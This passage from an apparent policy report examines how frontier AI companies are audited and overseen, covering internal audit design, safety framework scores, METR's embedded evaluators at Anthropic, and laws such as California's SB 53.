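Schuett also listed three limits of internal audit: it adds friction, senior management can capture it, and its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

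Skill may be the hardest of these to arrange. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had run its 2024 tests would not have noticed that some of them left out basic techniques. Researchers who have run such tests themselves are the most likely to notice, but many of them learned their methods from the colleagues they would be auditing, so they may overlook the same things.

Capture can happen gradually, because a chief executive who cannot fire the auditors may still influence their budget or be able to offer them a better job later. Friction is the easiest limit to accept, because finding a serious flaw is worth a few days' delay. But auditors need staff to speak frankly, and staff who see them as a nuisance will tell them less.

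Even a good audit may come too late, as Credit Suisse's audit of credit risk management did.

### Designing an audit function

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works out the practical choices, the first of which is what to audit. It distinguishes three levels and gives each a rating based on judgement, not measurement.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
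|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters and refusals | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation, overrides | Slowly | Low | Low |

A governance audit is the cheapest kind of audit and the best suited to finding lost dissent. Auditors could pick ten objections at random from those staff had raised about model tests and trace how far each one got. If managers had lost one objection in five, the sample would include at least one lost objection about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Auditors can sample only the objections they know about, so they would also have to ask staff about doubts that were never written down.

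Such an audit would show whether the executives heard an objection, but not whether the objection was right. To judge that, the auditors would need to examine the model or its tests, which costs more and requires scarce specialists.

The second choice is whom to employ. In-house auditors pose less of a security risk than an outside firm but are less independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The executive can see the most sensitive material, and each specialist can see what a particular audit requires. This also eases the skills shortage, because a developer need not find one person who understands biology, cybersecurity and corporate governance.

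How often to audit a subject depends on how fast it changes. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. If a procedure goes wrong at a random time, an annual audit finds the problem after six months on average, by which time the company will have released one or two more models. A quarterly audit finds it after about 46 days, usually before the next release. Auditing everything quarterly would be a heavy burden, so the paper recommends different frequencies for different subjects. Governance changes slowly enough for an annual audit, although the auditors should probably look again after a serious incident.

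The last choice is how much access to give auditors. Auditors who see only policies and formal reports are reading much the same summaries as the board. To find out what the summaries omit, they need interviews, incident records and internal test results, and for some questions the logs and code. More access increases the risk of a leak, which Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing through measures such as tiers of access, secure "clean rooms" and time limits.

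### What the safety frameworks promise

Few developers had committed to any of this by the end of 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

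Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75 percent on having an executive dedicated to risk, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, apparently scored zero. Most frameworks also didn't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, so employees at these companies might not know whom to persuade.

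Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a risk executive because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, the same post that concentrates its safety advice. Having a named officer is better than having nobody responsible, but these scores do not measure whether anyone can challenge that officer. The index of risk management at American banks had the same limitation.

Developers could improve quickly by copying one another. A company that adopted the best governance practices used among the twelve would score 75 percent on governance, compared with a median of 20 percent. This gap is the widest the study measured, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed.

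Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored written commitments, not what companies do. A developer may have a good audit team that its framework never mentions, or promise one and not keep the promise. The scores also involve subjective judgement and are now a year old. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its score could now be higher or lower, since the study found that some developers had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. OpenAI's framework had apparently not changed by early November.

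### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier developer have a team of them. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

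Anthropic already published long reports on its models, but long reports can still be incomplete. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlighted Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The chemical company's safety officer could likewise choose what to include in the summary that went to the chief executive and what to omit.

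Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November.

Anthropic described its arrangements on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

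Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR was then the only evaluator in the third tier, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, a non-profit focused on biological threats, was in the first tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also arranging evaluations by Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

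METR has slightly less access than an Anthropic employee. Mowshowitz wrote in his review of Amodei's second essay that the commitment had not fully held up in practice, because developers have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic has a specific reason to withhold details of model architecture, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. That compromise is reasonable for most questions. But a change in architecture could itself be the hazard, for example if it made a model's reasoning harder to follow, and METR would then need Anthropic's permission to examine it.

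### Who pays, and who can end the access

To count as independent under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators must hold no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which is funded by donations, meets the financial condition more easily than a consultancy that may want other business from the developer. For its separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR received free use of the company's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

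Operational independence is harder to achieve because evaluators need access to frontier models, which only a few companies can grant. An evaluator that offends one of these companies risks losing its evidence and much of its influence.

The tiers make this worse for newcomers. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but SecureBio is reviewing a company that will then decide whether to move it to a higher tier, and it cannot be sure that a harsh review won't harm its chances.

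Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Banks cannot choose or remove their supervisors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern. Because the access is voluntary, each company can presumably end it, though doing so would at least attract attention. Requiring a developer to give several months' notice and publish its reasons before ending access would make it harder to remove a critic.

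### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms seem to have been hard to get, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. OpenAI's later agreements will be a much weaker check if it kept that control.

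METR's November assessment of research speed shows how much redactions can matter. METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and readers cannot see most of the key evidence. The assessment began before the embedded scheme, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the two were separate.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Bot Mutiny reports that even METR's central estimate, 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis. Outside experts might settle on a different figure if they could see the data, but they cannot. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) observed that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. The redactions therefore put METR in the safety officer's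 position, as the only source of advice for everyone outside the company.

The embedded team's terms are better, but much depends on how narrow the categories turn out to be. Anthropic lists computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects. An evaluator who thought the company was moving too fast would need to discuss both.

### Where an evaluator's disagreement goes

METR can disagree publicly, which an Anthropic employee might find risky. But Anthropic could let METR publish an objection and then carry on as before. By the standards of effective challenge, METR has the competence and reasonably good incentives, but its influence comes mostly from publicity. Publicity also takes time, and the company may already be using a model internally while evaluators are writing about it.

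Embedded evaluators can also help employees who disagree with their managers. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. A researcher whose criticism of a risk report had no effect could therefore explain it to someone who does not report to the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff need to know this is allowed, especially after OpenAI dismissed the researcher who was its technical contact for METR. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers in general to allow private interviews with staff, which would make it harder for managers to identify a critic.

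The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's evidence. This protects secrets, but the team cannot simply ask those colleagues to check its conclusions. Six people who share an office and the same evidence may well miss the same things. A second team from another organisation would be a better safeguard than six more people from METR.

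Amodei went further in his second essay, on 30 November, proposing legislation with five elements, one of which would make embedded evaluators compulsory. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test models, and that regulators could block a model's release, or even its internal training or use, if the risk was unacceptable. An evaluator could then take an objection to a regulator with the power to stop the company. The regulator could be wrong, or come under political pressure as the NRC has. But a developer could not choose a more lenient one, which answers the main objection to giving OpenAI's own advisers a veto.

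### What existing laws require

Like the law that David Lochridge relied on at OceanGate, rules on AI may protect the person who objects without requiring anyone to consider the objection.

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that, under the code's eighth commitment, a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages the most serious risks adequately. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Internal auditors could do this work, but the company may choose someone else.

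The same commitment covers risk culture. Its examples of a healthy culture include letting staff challenge decisions about serious risks, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about such risks. These examples of good practice do not create a procedure like NASA's, and an employee cannot use them to demand a written reply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

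California's SB 53 comes closer to requiring an answer. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who work on the most serious safety risks. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. The law also forbids retaliation.

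This would get the chemical company engineer's warning to the board even if the safety officer disagreed with it. But the channel covers information about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. A researcher who merely thinks a test was too easy might not qualify. A company could also tell her that it had investigated and closed the matter, without explaining why it thought she was wrong.

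SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for this law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore carry no fine. Other developers have the same incentive to keep their most useful promises out of the document the state can enforce.

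Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. At the current pace, a developer would release about three major models between audits, so the audits would be better suited to checking how a company handles objections than to settling an objection to a particular model. An audit would include dissent only if the auditors asked for it.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies than the evaluator agreements. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it along with Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Such a committee could be a good place to send a dissenting assessment. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it gives an employee no right to a hearing, an answer or protection.

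Stronger federal law will be difficult to pass. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. The article describes unclear signs that majorities that large might support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and requiring incidents to be reported to Congress. Congress may therefore protect employees who object well before it requires their employers to respond to the objections.
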